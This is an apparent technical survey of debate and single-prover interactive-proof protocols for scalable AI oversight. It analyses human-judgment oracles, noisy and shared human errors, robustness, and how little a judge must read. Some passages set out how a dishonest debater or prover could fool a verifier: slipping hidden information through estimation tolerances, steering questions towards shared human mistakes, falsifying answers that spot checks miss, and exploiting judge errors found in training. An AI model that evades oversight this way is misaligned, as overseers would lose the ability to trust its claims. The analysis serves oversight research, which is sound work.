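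Another problem is that such a transcript would prove only what M computed, not that M's conclusion is true. Someone could check every multiplication inside a neural network and confirm that it output "this drug is safe" without learning whether the drug is safe. For the theorem to be useful, people must have reason to trust M's conclusion, and simple steps alone don't guarantee that.

The debaters must also predict the oracle accurately. If an honest Alice predicts 1,000 human judgments and is right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, she has about a 37% chance of getting them all right. An opponent who finds even one mistake wins, even if it doesn't affect the final answer. An honest Bob has a similar problem, because the first difference between his run and Alice's may be his own mistake.

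Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. These protocols do not require equal ability, since the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The honest debater must, however, be able to run M in full and predict every human answer that M calls for. The objection about truthfulness is stronger because, as with the 2018 theorem, training may not find the honest strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and they leave open whether debaters could succeed with an oracle that is only approximately correct.

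## When the judge's answers are noisy or wrong

The protocols so far that use human judgment as an oracle assume that every query has one fixed, correct answer. People may have no answer, though they can say so. Their answers may also vary at random. For example, 75 out of 100 raters might see a flaw in a study while the other 25 don't. Or nearly all the raters may confidently give the same wrong answer.

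Random variation mainly increases the number of questions needed, because people's answers scatter around the truth and enough repetition will reveal it. A shared mistake leaves a gap in the judge's information. If everyone believes that a drug is safe, they will say so whether or not it is, so further questioning can't separate the two possibilities, and the judge may not notice that anything is missing.

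### Debating a probability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model random variation by making the oracle random. Each query returns "yes" with some probability, and repeating it gives an independent answer, as if a new rater answered each time. The procedure M is now random too, and must output "yes" more than two-thirds of the time when that is the right answer and less than one-third of the time when it isn't.

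Alice claims that M would say "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. She and Bob then act out one run of M, bit by bit:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. If the step is a query to human judgment, this is the share of people she expects to say "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
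3. Bob either lets the run continue or stops it to dispute the probability.
4. If Bob stops the run, V puts the disputed query to people many times. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers is too far from Alice's figure, and otherwise Alice wins.
5. If Bob never stops the run, the last bit decides the debate.

Alice can't rig the coin toss by submitting a low number. If Bob's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so is the fractional part of the sum, whatever Alice submits, so one honest debater is enough to make the toss fair. The protocol uses separate copies of the debaters here so that neither number can depend on the other.

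In the review of caffeine studies, Alice might exclude a study and say that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, V sends the study to raters. Alice loses if 40% of them see a flaw, and also if 95% do, because she has to predict the share and not just the majority view.

The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. It can lose even if it plays perfectly, because a single run of M sometimes ends in the less likely answer. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates raises the probability to 99%.

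### Small errors that add up

V can only estimate a probability, so it has to let small errors pass, and Alice could exploit this at every step. Suppose M asks one person about each of the 1,000 clauses in a contract and approves the contract only if nobody objects. If each clause has a 0.15% chance of drawing an objection, M approves the contract 22% of the time, so the right answer is "no". But if Alice puts that chance at zero for every clause, an error of only 0.15 percentage points each time, the run always ends in approval.

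Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be *K-Lipschitz*, which limits how much small changes in the oracle can affect the result. If O is the real oracle and O′ is any other, then for every question x:

|P[M with O says "yes" to x] − P[M with O′ says "yes" to x]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any query)

In the contract example, a change of 0.15 points in each answer moved the result by 78 points, so K is at least 518. Any procedure with T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, but the theorem is useful only when K is much smaller than T.

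K also depends on public opinion. Suppose M takes the majority of 10,000 answers. If 70% of people would say "yes" to each question, K is about 5, because opinion would have to move a long way to change the result. If only 51% would say "yes", K is about 55. Someone who writes a plan for M may therefore need to find out how divided people are before they can know K.

### How many answers V needs

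The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up. When Bob objects, V collects r = 192 d² log 100 answers and rules against Alice if her figure is off by 1/(4d) or more. An honest Bob objects only if his estimate differs from hers by at least 1/(2d), which is twice V's tolerance. This margin allows for sampling error, so a justified objection nearly always succeeds.

If K = 1 and the logarithms are natural, as they are in the proof, r is about 20 million. At one minute per answer, settling one dispute would take about 166 years of full-time work. The table applies the formula to the examples above.

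| Procedure M | K, roughly | V's tolerance, in percentage points | Human answers to settle one dispute | Human answers in one full run of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one person about one clause chosen at random | 1 | 0.17 | 20 million | 1 |
| Majority of 10,000 answers, opinion split 70–30 | 5 | 0.03 | 500 million | 10,000 |
| Majority of 10,000 answers, opinion split 51–49 | 55 | 0.003 | 60 billion | 10,000 |
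| No objection to any of 1,000 clauses | 518 | 0.0003 | 5 trillion | 1,000 |

In all these cases, running M in full would take far less human labour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of queries constant because, for a fixed K, it doesn't grow with T. But a debate with K = 1 saves human labour only if M would otherwise need tens of millions of answers. In general, they say, the theorem gives real savings only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

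The constants are loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives V the same reliability with about 3.3 million answers for K = 1. But better constants can't remove the factor of K², because measuring a percentage ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many answers. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with different constants that Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust over those in the paper. The *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers the protocol's correctness and counts only oracle queries as time. In the code posted with Irving's (2023) *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, the coin toss is part of the rules rather than a step the debaters carry out.

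The protocol also requires very accurate predictions from the debaters. For K = 1, an honest Alice has to predict at every step the share of people who would say "yes" to within about 0.08 percentage points. By comparison, an opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Alice can simulate as many raters as she likes, but her prediction still won't be accurate enough if her model of people is off by a point.

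### What the tolerance lets through

A debater can also use V's tolerance to pursue goals other than winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* considers an Alice who argues for the right answer but slightly adjusts her probabilities to convey something else. For example, in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, she could favour evidence that points to neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

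In the formal model, a hidden fact Q is either +1 or −1, and Alice adds Δ × Q to each of her honest estimates. If Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that M outputs "yes". The information about Q in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches a fixed share of the total. For K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Alice could need several million steps to reveal much about a single yes-or-no fact.

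The result applies only if every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%, so it doesn't cover a debate that consists mostly of arithmetic. It also concerns only whether the transcript contains information about Q, which a human reader might not notice or be influenced by.

The paper's remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. Averaging over many steps tends to cancel random errors but not a consistent bias. But to catch a bias of 1/2,400 when K = 1, the window must cover 256 steps, and by the paper's formula V would need about 11 billion human answers. Like the original protocol, the check needs an oracle that gives independent answers even when V repeats a query.

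### Mistakes that people share

More answers don't help if most raters make the same mistake. Suppose a caffeine study left out every student who dropped the course, and 70% of raters don't see why that matters. A randomly chosen rater has a 30% chance of spotting the flaw, but the majority of 101 raters almost never does. In the stochastic protocol, Alice wins the dispute by saying that 30% of people would see a flaw. V could confirm her figure by collecting 20 million answers, but wouldn't learn from them that the 30% are right.

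Partly shared mistakes also limit the value of extra votes. If errors have a correlation of just 0.01, any number of votes is worth at most 100 independent ones, according to the blog post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*.

Shared mistakes are more dangerous when the debaters choose which step V checks. Suppose M requires a million human judgments and people get 0.1% of them wrong. A random check would land on a misjudged step only one time in a thousand, but Bob can choose any of the roughly 1,000 steps that people misjudge. If Alice has written the truth throughout, he can win by naming one of them.

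Alice can protect herself by predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, as the theorems require. She then wins, but M's conclusion rests on about 1,000 wrong answers. If Alice also writes the plan, she can build it around questions that people get wrong.

In practice, a judge's errors may be systematic, and training may exploit them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in the supervision of AI systems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. In the experiments reported in *debate with self play best of n optimization*, stronger AI systems debated before weaker AI judges. The experimenters imitated training by generating several answers and keeping the best-scoring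 one. In some cases, choosing from ten answers was enough to exploit the judge's errors, though longer debates were more robust.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong about some queries, chosen either by an adversary or at random.

### Letting Bob overrule some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial solution. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a rule for rejecting human answers that covers at most that fraction of questions. When V asks a question the rule covers, Bob replaces the human answer with any answer he likes.

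If Alice exploits human mistakes, Bob can reject those answers and supply the right ones. But he can also reject correct answers, so Alice loses even with a true claim if it depends on too few judgments. If both have unlimited computation, she can win exactly when some argument for her claim still holds no matter which ε-fraction of the answers is wrong.

Bob can't write his rule down, because it has to cover every question V might ask. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob before the argument begins, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each answer. Cliff starts from the same state each time, so Bob can't change the rule when an answer turns out to be inconvenient. V tests Cliff on sample questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. This is difficult because Cliff has to work out in advance which judgments will matter. Irving would prefer to build the rule gradually,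 but doesn't know how to do so when different branches of an argument lead to overlapping questions.

The fraction ε must also be defined over a particular set of questions. If these are the questions people normally face, the debaters may steer towards strange questions that people usually get wrong, which could be a tiny share of normal questions but most of what V asks. If they are the questions that trained debaters actually ask, the assumption is harder to believe, because the debaters have an incentive to find people's mistakes.

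The researcher Wei Dai raised a related objection in a comment on the post, that the questions relevant to any one debate may be such a tiny fraction of all questions that Bob could reject every answer that matters. In the caffeine review, 0.1% of all the questions people face could easily include the judgments about all 400 studies. In that case, Alice would lose however good her evidence was.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without an independent source of correct answers. Irving replied that larger or more expert teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. He also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lowering it a little, but conceded that this second method "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much caution the system can tolerate while still making progress, which may have little to do with how often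 people are wrong. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, noted that people make more mistakes when they are tired or manipulated, which would let the debaters themselves raise the error rate.

### Arguments that don't depend on one answer

Irving's rule rewards arguments that still hold when some answers are wrong. Li and colleagues give a way to measure a similar property. In their protocol, Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed in advance how the sub-claims determine the claim. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim, Alice breaks it down in turn, and after d levels a person answers the remaining question.

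Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it support it. If she says that 66 do, her conclusion can be wrong only if at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. If it is wrong, Bob can pick one of the claims at random and have at least a 17-in-66 chance, about 1 in 4, of finding a false one. If she says that only 50 do, a single false claim could overturn the majority, so his chance may be as low as 1 in 50.

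The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible total of all the weights. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first case and 50 in the second.

Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong form a critical set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which ones are false. Chen and colleagues use a similar robustness in proofs by a single AI.

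The rules cap ρ at every level, so a debate with d levels exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates would expose the claim with 99% probability. Each debate needs one human answer, whereas a full check with 99 sub-claims at each level would need about 9.5 billion answers. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only query human judgment and all the final questions are different.

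The protocol improves on the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025). According to Li and colleagues, the older protocol handles the same problems but guarantees correct verdicts only on average over many questions. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question.

Li and colleagues justify the cap by saying that people should distrust a highly sensitive argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step. But their theorems assume an oracle that always gives the same answer and is right by definition. If people get a final question wrong, an Alice who tells the truth about it loses any debate that ends there, and a dishonest Bob can steer the debate towards it. Alice can avoid this only by predicting the mistake and giving the same wrong answer.

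The cap still gives some protection if she does. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, people could misjudge 16 of those 66 without changing the majority. But the protection weakens with depth. If every level has the same 66-to-33 split, reversing the conclusion after five levels takes 17⁵ wrong answers, or about 1.4 million, which is only 0.015% of the 9.5 billion final questions. The mistakes would have to be on particular questions, but Alice has some control over where they occur because she chooses how to break down the claim.

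## Why oracle access defeats most proofs by a single AI

Debate relies on a second AI to object to the first, but in classical complexity theory one AI would be enough. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE problem. Theorists write this as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have single-prover interactive proofs. Debate also decides PSPACE, but Shamir's protocol does so without an honest opponent. His protocol no longer works when the computation includes calls to human judgment.

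### Turning logic into arithmetic

Shamir's method rewrites logic as arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These formulas agree with logic at 0 and 1, but they also have values at other numbers, and the verifier uses those values to catch lies.

Suppose the question is how many of the four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true. The answer is three, but the prover says four. All sums are modulo 101, and the verifier accepts only straight-line formulas.

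1. The verifier asks for the count as a formula in x, already added up over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2 at x = 0 and x = 1, a total of 3. The prover needs a total of 4, so it sends a false formula, such as 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 40. The false formula gives 81 and the true one gives 41, so the prover now has to defend 81.
3. The prover sends a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 81. The true formula, 40 − 39y, adds up to 41, so the prover's formula is false again. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, works out x + y − xy at (40, 7) for itself, and compares.

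Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the lie has at most a 1-in-101 chance of surviving each random choice. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the same method, with a larger number in place of 101, takes only 300 rounds and one final evaluation. Shamir's theorem extends the idea to all of PSPACE.

The verifier can do the last step because it can see how the formula is built. Suppose instead that it must ask a lawyer whether a contract is fair, where x is 1 if the contract has a penalty clause and y is 1 if it has a notice period. The lawyer can't answer for x = 40 and y = 7 because no such contract exists. Some polynomial matches the lawyer's answers on the four possible contracts, but the verifier needs all four answers to evaluate it at (40, 7). With 30 optional clauses, it would need about a billion. The midpoint debate avoids this because the verifier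 checks only one step, and if that step requires asking the lawyer, the question is about a real contract.

### Theorems that fail with an oracle

A result *relativizes* if it stays true when every party gets access to the same arbitrary oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay introduced the idea in 1975 with two oracles, one that makes P equal to NP and one that makes them different. *Relativization*, by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, says it had been a central theme of complexity theory for almost two decades. The PSPACE theorem for debate relativizes, but IP = PSPACE does not.

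Chang, Chor and colleagues (1994), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that IP differs from PSPACE for almost all oracles, meaning that if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers, the two classes differ with probability 1. They also showed that with such an oracle, a single prover can't even handle coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" has a short proof. For example, a prover might claim that an oracle answers "no" to every string of 100 bits. A single "yes" would disprove the claim, but to confirm it, the verifier would have to rule out a "yes" among about 10³⁰ strings, and it can query only a tiny fraction of them. (With a random oracle the problem has to be slightly more complicated, since about half the answers are "yes".) Without an oracle, a single prover can handle all of coNP.

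The PCP theorem also fails with some oracles. It states that anyone can rewrite the proof for an NP problem so that a verifier can check it by reading three randomly chosen bits. In 1994, Fortnow constructed an oracle for which no such rewriting exists. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) recount in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that with this oracle, for any fixed k, some NP problem requires the verifier to read more than n^k bits of the proof.

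The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concluded in 2025 that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, and Chen and colleagues quote this claim to motivate their work. I think the claim is right for questions that depend on human judgment, but not for every task that matters for safety. If the question is whether a program meets a mathematical specification, the verifier can inspect every step, so the classical theorems apply.

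### One false answer among a thousand

When a theorem fails to relativize, a weaker version of it might still do so. Barbara and her co-authors rule out such a version for single-prover proofs that save the verifier a substantial share of the oracle queries. They use a random oracle and a computation whose output depends on every oracle answer.

A simple example is a computation that sends the oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. Suppose the number is odd, but a cheating prover claims it is even. The prover picks one of the 1,000 questions at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise does what an honest prover would do. If the verifier never asks the oracle that question, everything it sees is consistent with the claim being true.

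A verifier that makes ten queries has a 1% chance of asking the question the prover lied about. If it accepts true claims at least two-thirds of the time, it must accept this false one almost as often. It would need at least 334 queries to accept false claims at most one-third of the time. More rounds of conversation don't help, because the cheating prover sends the same messages as an honest one. Assuming that cheaters have limited computing power doesn't help either, because this cheater does hardly more work than an honest prover. Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the length of the computation.

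Because the verifier can make only a limited number of queries, it has an information gap, like the judge in the review of caffeine studies, unless an honest opponent names the false answer. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) identify two earlier ways around the impossibility result. One is to rely on an honest opponent, as in debate, and the other is to consider only computations whose results don't depend on just a few answers.

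### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues take the second approach. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If some questions depend on earlier answers, those questions may change too, but only directly altered answers count toward the fraction.

Robustness makes spot checks useful, because a prover who wants to reverse the output has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

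1. The prover runs the computation, lists every query with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can later reveal any entry and prove that the entry belongs to the list, but it can't change one without breaking the cryptography.
2. The prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint that makes the computation output "yes". The answers are now ordinary data, so this step involves no oracle, and a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 handles it with little work for the verifier.
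3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects the claim if any answer differs.

Suppose ε is 1% and the computation calls for 10,000 human judgments. A false claim requires more than 100 false answers. The verifier checks 200 entries, and the chance that it misses all the false ones is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Seven runs, with 1,400 human answers in total, bring the chance below one in a million. The number of checks and these bounds on the chance of a miss would be the same for a computation with ten million judgments.

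Like an honest debater, an honest prover can lose through a wrong prediction. If it is right 99.9% of the time, it has about an 82% chance of passing 200 checks but only a 25% chance of passing 1,400. The verifier could instead tolerate a few mismatches. In 1,400 checks, this honest prover would average between one and two mismatches, while a prover with a false claim would average more than 14. The verifier could safely ignore errors as rare as the honest prover's because they can't change the output of a robust computation. The cross-examination protocol doesn't allow a debater any mismatches.

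### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A prover with unlimited computing power could break the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against such a prover, but in these the verifier cannot rely on a fingerprint to hold the prover to its list. If the original input fixes all the questions in advance, the verifier can use a classical interactive proof to check that the prover stated the questions correctly, and then query the oracle about the answers.

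The harder case is a review in which people first judge which studies are flawed and then answer questions about the remaining ones, so the second set of questions depends on the first set of answers. A cheating prover could wait to see which entries the verifier requests, and then invent an altered set of first-stage answers that leads to convenient second-stage questions. The altered set would differ from the true answers in only a few places, so a spot check might miss the changes.

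Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum of each stage before the checks begin. Suppose the five true answers in the first stage are no, yes, no, no, yes, and the checksum is the sum of the positions of the "yes" answers, 2 + 5 = 7. Changing one answer would make the sum 8, 5, 10, 11 or 2, depending on which one. The prover can lie about the sum, but each sum matches at most one list within one change of the truth, so the prover must choose its lie before it knows what the verifier will check. The real checksums use error-correcting codes that do the same for many changes at once, and their length grows with the number of changes allowed.

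The table lists the resources each protocol uses, leaving out constants, most logarithmic factors and the length of a query. The input has length n, ℓ is the number of oracle queries in the full computation, and d is the number of stages those queries fall into. D is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. In the first two rows, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ.

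| Type of computation | Works against | Verifier's time | Verifier's queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Any prover | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Any prover | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | n | 1 | log n |

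The term εℓD limits how much time the verifier saves in the first two rows. When ε is 1% and the longest chain has more than 100 steps, εℓD is larger than ℓ, so the verifier takes more steps than the full computation has oracle queries. These protocols still reduce the number of human answers needed, but they may save little computing time. The third protocol avoids the εℓD term by relying on cryptography.

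*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) removes the conversation. The prover writes a short proof that it can update as the computation continues, for instance during a long exchange with a user. The verifier makes on the order of λ/ε queries, where λ sets the level of security. With ε at 1% and λ at 128, a common choice, that is about 12,800 human answers, up to a constant factor. The verifier also needs a secret key, which hides the entries it will check. If the prover could predict them, it could answer correctly for those entries and falsify the rest.

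### Oracles that are polynomials

The protocol in the last row of the table doesn't require robustness, but it does require the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial, G, and all the answers in another, F. The verifier picks a random number u and queries the oracle at G(u). The result should equal F(u). Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so even one false answer among millions would almost certainly produce a mismatch.

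However, G(u) usually doesn't correspond to a real question. The oracle has to answer questions like the one about a contract with x = 40, which no lawyer can answer. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database such as the web as the oracle, because any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But the value of the extension at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to process the whole database to answer one query. They describe the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might one day include some kinds of human judgment.

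### One prover or two

Chen and colleagues' more serious objection to debate is that it needs a truthful debater. A debate judge may accept false claims if training fails to produce a competent critic. A single prover has a real advantage here, because the verifier rejects its proofs if training fails to make it honest, and the developers learn that something is wrong.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that debate would need guarantees that training explores enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. A single-prover protocol doesn't need a critic to find hidden flaws, but its honest prover still has to learn to produce valid proofs, and people still have to give good answers. The verifier also needs a description of the computation the prover should carry out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody knows how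 to perform the task.

Removing the critic requires the robustness assumption. Cross-examination needs at most one human answer, even when a single mistake among a million steps would change the result, but a single prover can't achieve this.

### Whether human judgment is robust

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. This is plausible for conclusions that average over many judgments. If a review combines 10,000 studies of similar size, misjudging 100 of them will often leave the result unchanged. But the result might change if one enormous trial dominates the average, or if the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

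The assumption fails for tasks in which every part has to be right, such as the contracts that Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and one is disastrous. A prover can get it approved by falsifying a single answer, so the computation isn't robust even to changes in 0.1% of the answers. The 2/ε formula would then give more than 2,000 checks, when asking about every clause takes only 1,000. The same problem arises in searching a program for a back door or a long plan for one dangerous step, which are cases where a dishonest AI would have most reason to hide something.

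Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces random human error, but it doesn't solve the problem with the contract. If 101 people judge each clause and all agree, the prover has to falsify 51 answers to reverse the verdict on the bad clause. But there are now 101,000 answers, so 51 is 0.05% of them, and the verifier needs about 4,000 checks. Redundancy would have to link different clauses, so that a lie about one forced the prover to lie about many others. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalize redundancy and which real tasks are robust. Spot checks, like debate, can't catch mistakes that people share.

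Digital signatures remove the need for robustness. Chiesa and colleagues, and independently Goldwasser and Kalai, consider an oracle that signs each answer together with the question. The prover then shows that it holds a valid signature for every answer it used. Checking signatures is ordinary computation, so the verifier makes no oracle queries. Chiesa and colleagues describe this as replacing the honest opponent with trust in whoever signs. The method suits databases and laboratory instruments, which can easily sign their answers. But a lawyer has to make a judgment before signing it, and an AI can predict the judgment but not the signature. A signed proof about a contract with 1,000 clauses would therefore take 1,000 human answers, which is the labour Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to avoid.

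## How little of the debate the judge needs to read

The models so far limit the judge's computing time or the number of questions put to people. Under either limit, the judge can still read the whole question being debated, which may be a million bits long. But a person with ten minutes to spend on a long report can't read it all. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures this limited attention by counting every bit the judge reads, from either the question or the debate.

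In the formal model, a function f turns an input x of n bits into a single bit, 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes". Two debaters with unlimited computing power see the whole input. Alice now argues for "no" and Bob for "yes", and they take turns writing bits for a fixed number of rounds. The judge may then read up to ℓ bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each one in the light of those it has already read, and gives a verdict. The protocol is valid if whichever debater is right can always force the right verdict. The *Debate Query Complexity* of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which a valid protocol exists. (The paper's definition says at one point that the judge knows the input and the debaters don't, but its proofs need the reverse.)

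DQC counts only the bits the judge reads. It doesn't limit the length of the transcript or how much computation the judge does on those bits, and it assumes the judge knows f and the rules of the debate from the start.

Suppose a company has 1,024 warehouses with 1,024 fire alarms in each, and the input has one bit per alarm, recording whether it works. The question is whether every warehouse has at least one working alarm. Alice says no and names a warehouse where she says every alarm is broken. This takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Bob uses another 10 bits to name an alarm in that warehouse that he says works. The judge reads both names and checks that one alarm, so it reaches a verdict after reading 21 bits, although the input has more than a million.

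No protocol could manage with 20. The first bit a judge reads is always the same one, the second can be either of two, the third any of four, and so on. Over all possible debates, a judge that reads 20 bits can therefore reach at most 1,048,575 different places, and there are 1,048,576 alarms. It has to be able to reach all of them, because it can't catch a lie about an alarm it never checks. By the same count, DQC(f) is greater than log n for any f that depends on all n of its input bits. (Logarithms here are to base 2.)

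### Walking down a circuit

The general bounds use *Boolean circuits*, networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the final output. A circuit for the alarm question has 1,048,575 gates and a depth of 20.

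The alarm debate is a walk down this circuit from the output to a single input, and the same walk works for any circuit. The walk adapts a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study communication between two parties. At each AND gate, Alice points to an input that she says is 0, because an AND gate outputs 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0. At each OR gate, Bob points to an input that he says is 1, because an OR gate outputs 1 only if at least one of its inputs is 1. When they reach a bit of x, the judge reads it and uses it as the verdict.

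If the true output is 0, Alice can keep the walk on gates whose true value is 0. She chooses one at every AND gate, and when an OR gate's value is 0 both of its inputs are 0, so Bob has no way out. If the true output is 1, Bob can keep the walk on 1s in the same way. The judge reads one bit for each gate on the path and one bit of the input, so

DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1.

This works well for shallow circuits, but many calculations are long chains in which each step depends on the one before. For a circuit with a million inputs and a depth of a million, the bound is a million and one bits, which is no better than having the judge read the whole input.

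### Naming one wrong gate

For deep circuits, the paper uses the form of cross-examination in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other names an error. With a circuit of a million gates, it goes like this:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value he says is wrong. He needs 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, the value Alice wrote for that gate, and the gate's two inputs, which makes 23 bits.

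Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs. He also wins by naming the final gate if Alice has written 1 there, since she has then conceded. Otherwise Alice wins. Where a gate takes a bit straight from x, the judge reads that bit from x itself, so Alice can't base a faultless calculation on false data. For any circuit,

DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3.

Bob can't mislead the judge by leaving out an entry that the disputed step depends on, as he could in the earlier version of cross-examination, because the circuit's wiring determines which two entries matter. But the judge has to know the wiring. A full list of the connections between a million gates would take about 40 million bits, or five megabytes, and DQC counts none of it. If the circuit is regular, like the one for the alarms, a short program can generate the wiring, but somebody has to write the right program.

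The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much time a person would spend. Twenty of the 23 bits only locate the gate, so a computer could use them to display it, and the person would check just that gate. But in a realistic argument the disputed step might be whether one paragraph follows from two others, and reading three paragraphs takes much longer than reading three bits.

### Debating what the judge would have decided

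The main theorem applies cross-examination to the judge's own work:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

According to the theorem, the problems that a debate can settle while the judge reads at most some fixed multiple of log n bits are exactly those that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and an advice string.

An example shows why every problem on the left is also on the right. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win at Go. In an ordinary debate, the two AI systems play a game, and the judge reads all the moves, checks that they are legal and scores the final board. A circuit could do the judge's job instead. After the game, Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate, without following the game. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads log m + 3 bits.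 A polynomial-time judge has a circuit of at most nᶜ gates for some fixed c, so the judge reads at most c log n + 3 bits. Any advice can be built into the circuit as bits with fixed values.

Cross-examining the new judge in the same way doesn't further reduce the number of bits read, because a judge that reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates. Cross-examining that circuit would require reading ℓ + 3 bits.

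The other half of the proof starts with a judge that reads a·log n bits, where a is a constant. There are fewer than nᵃ positions in the transcript that such a judge could ever read, so the debaters can skip every round that contains none of them. An honest debater's strategy works against every possible reply, so the debater can imagine any reply in a skipped round and continue from there. This cuts the debate to polynomial length.

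That still leaves the judge's method of deciding where to look. Since DQC counts only reading, the method could be one that no machine can carry out, and it could be completely different for inputs of 1,000 bits and inputs of 1,001. But the judge reads so little that a table can describe everything it might do. Here is the table for a company with two warehouses, A and B, and two alarms in each:

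| Bits read so far | What the judge does next |
|---|---|
| None | Read Alice's bit, which names a warehouse |
| 0 | Read Bob's bit, which names an alarm |
| 1 | Read Bob's bit, which names an alarm |
| 00 | Check alarm 1 in warehouse A |
| 01 | Check alarm 2 in warehouse A |
| 10 | Check alarm 1 in warehouse B |
| 11 | Check alarm 2 in warehouse B |
| Any three bits | Rule "yes" if the last bit is 1 and "no" if it is 0 |

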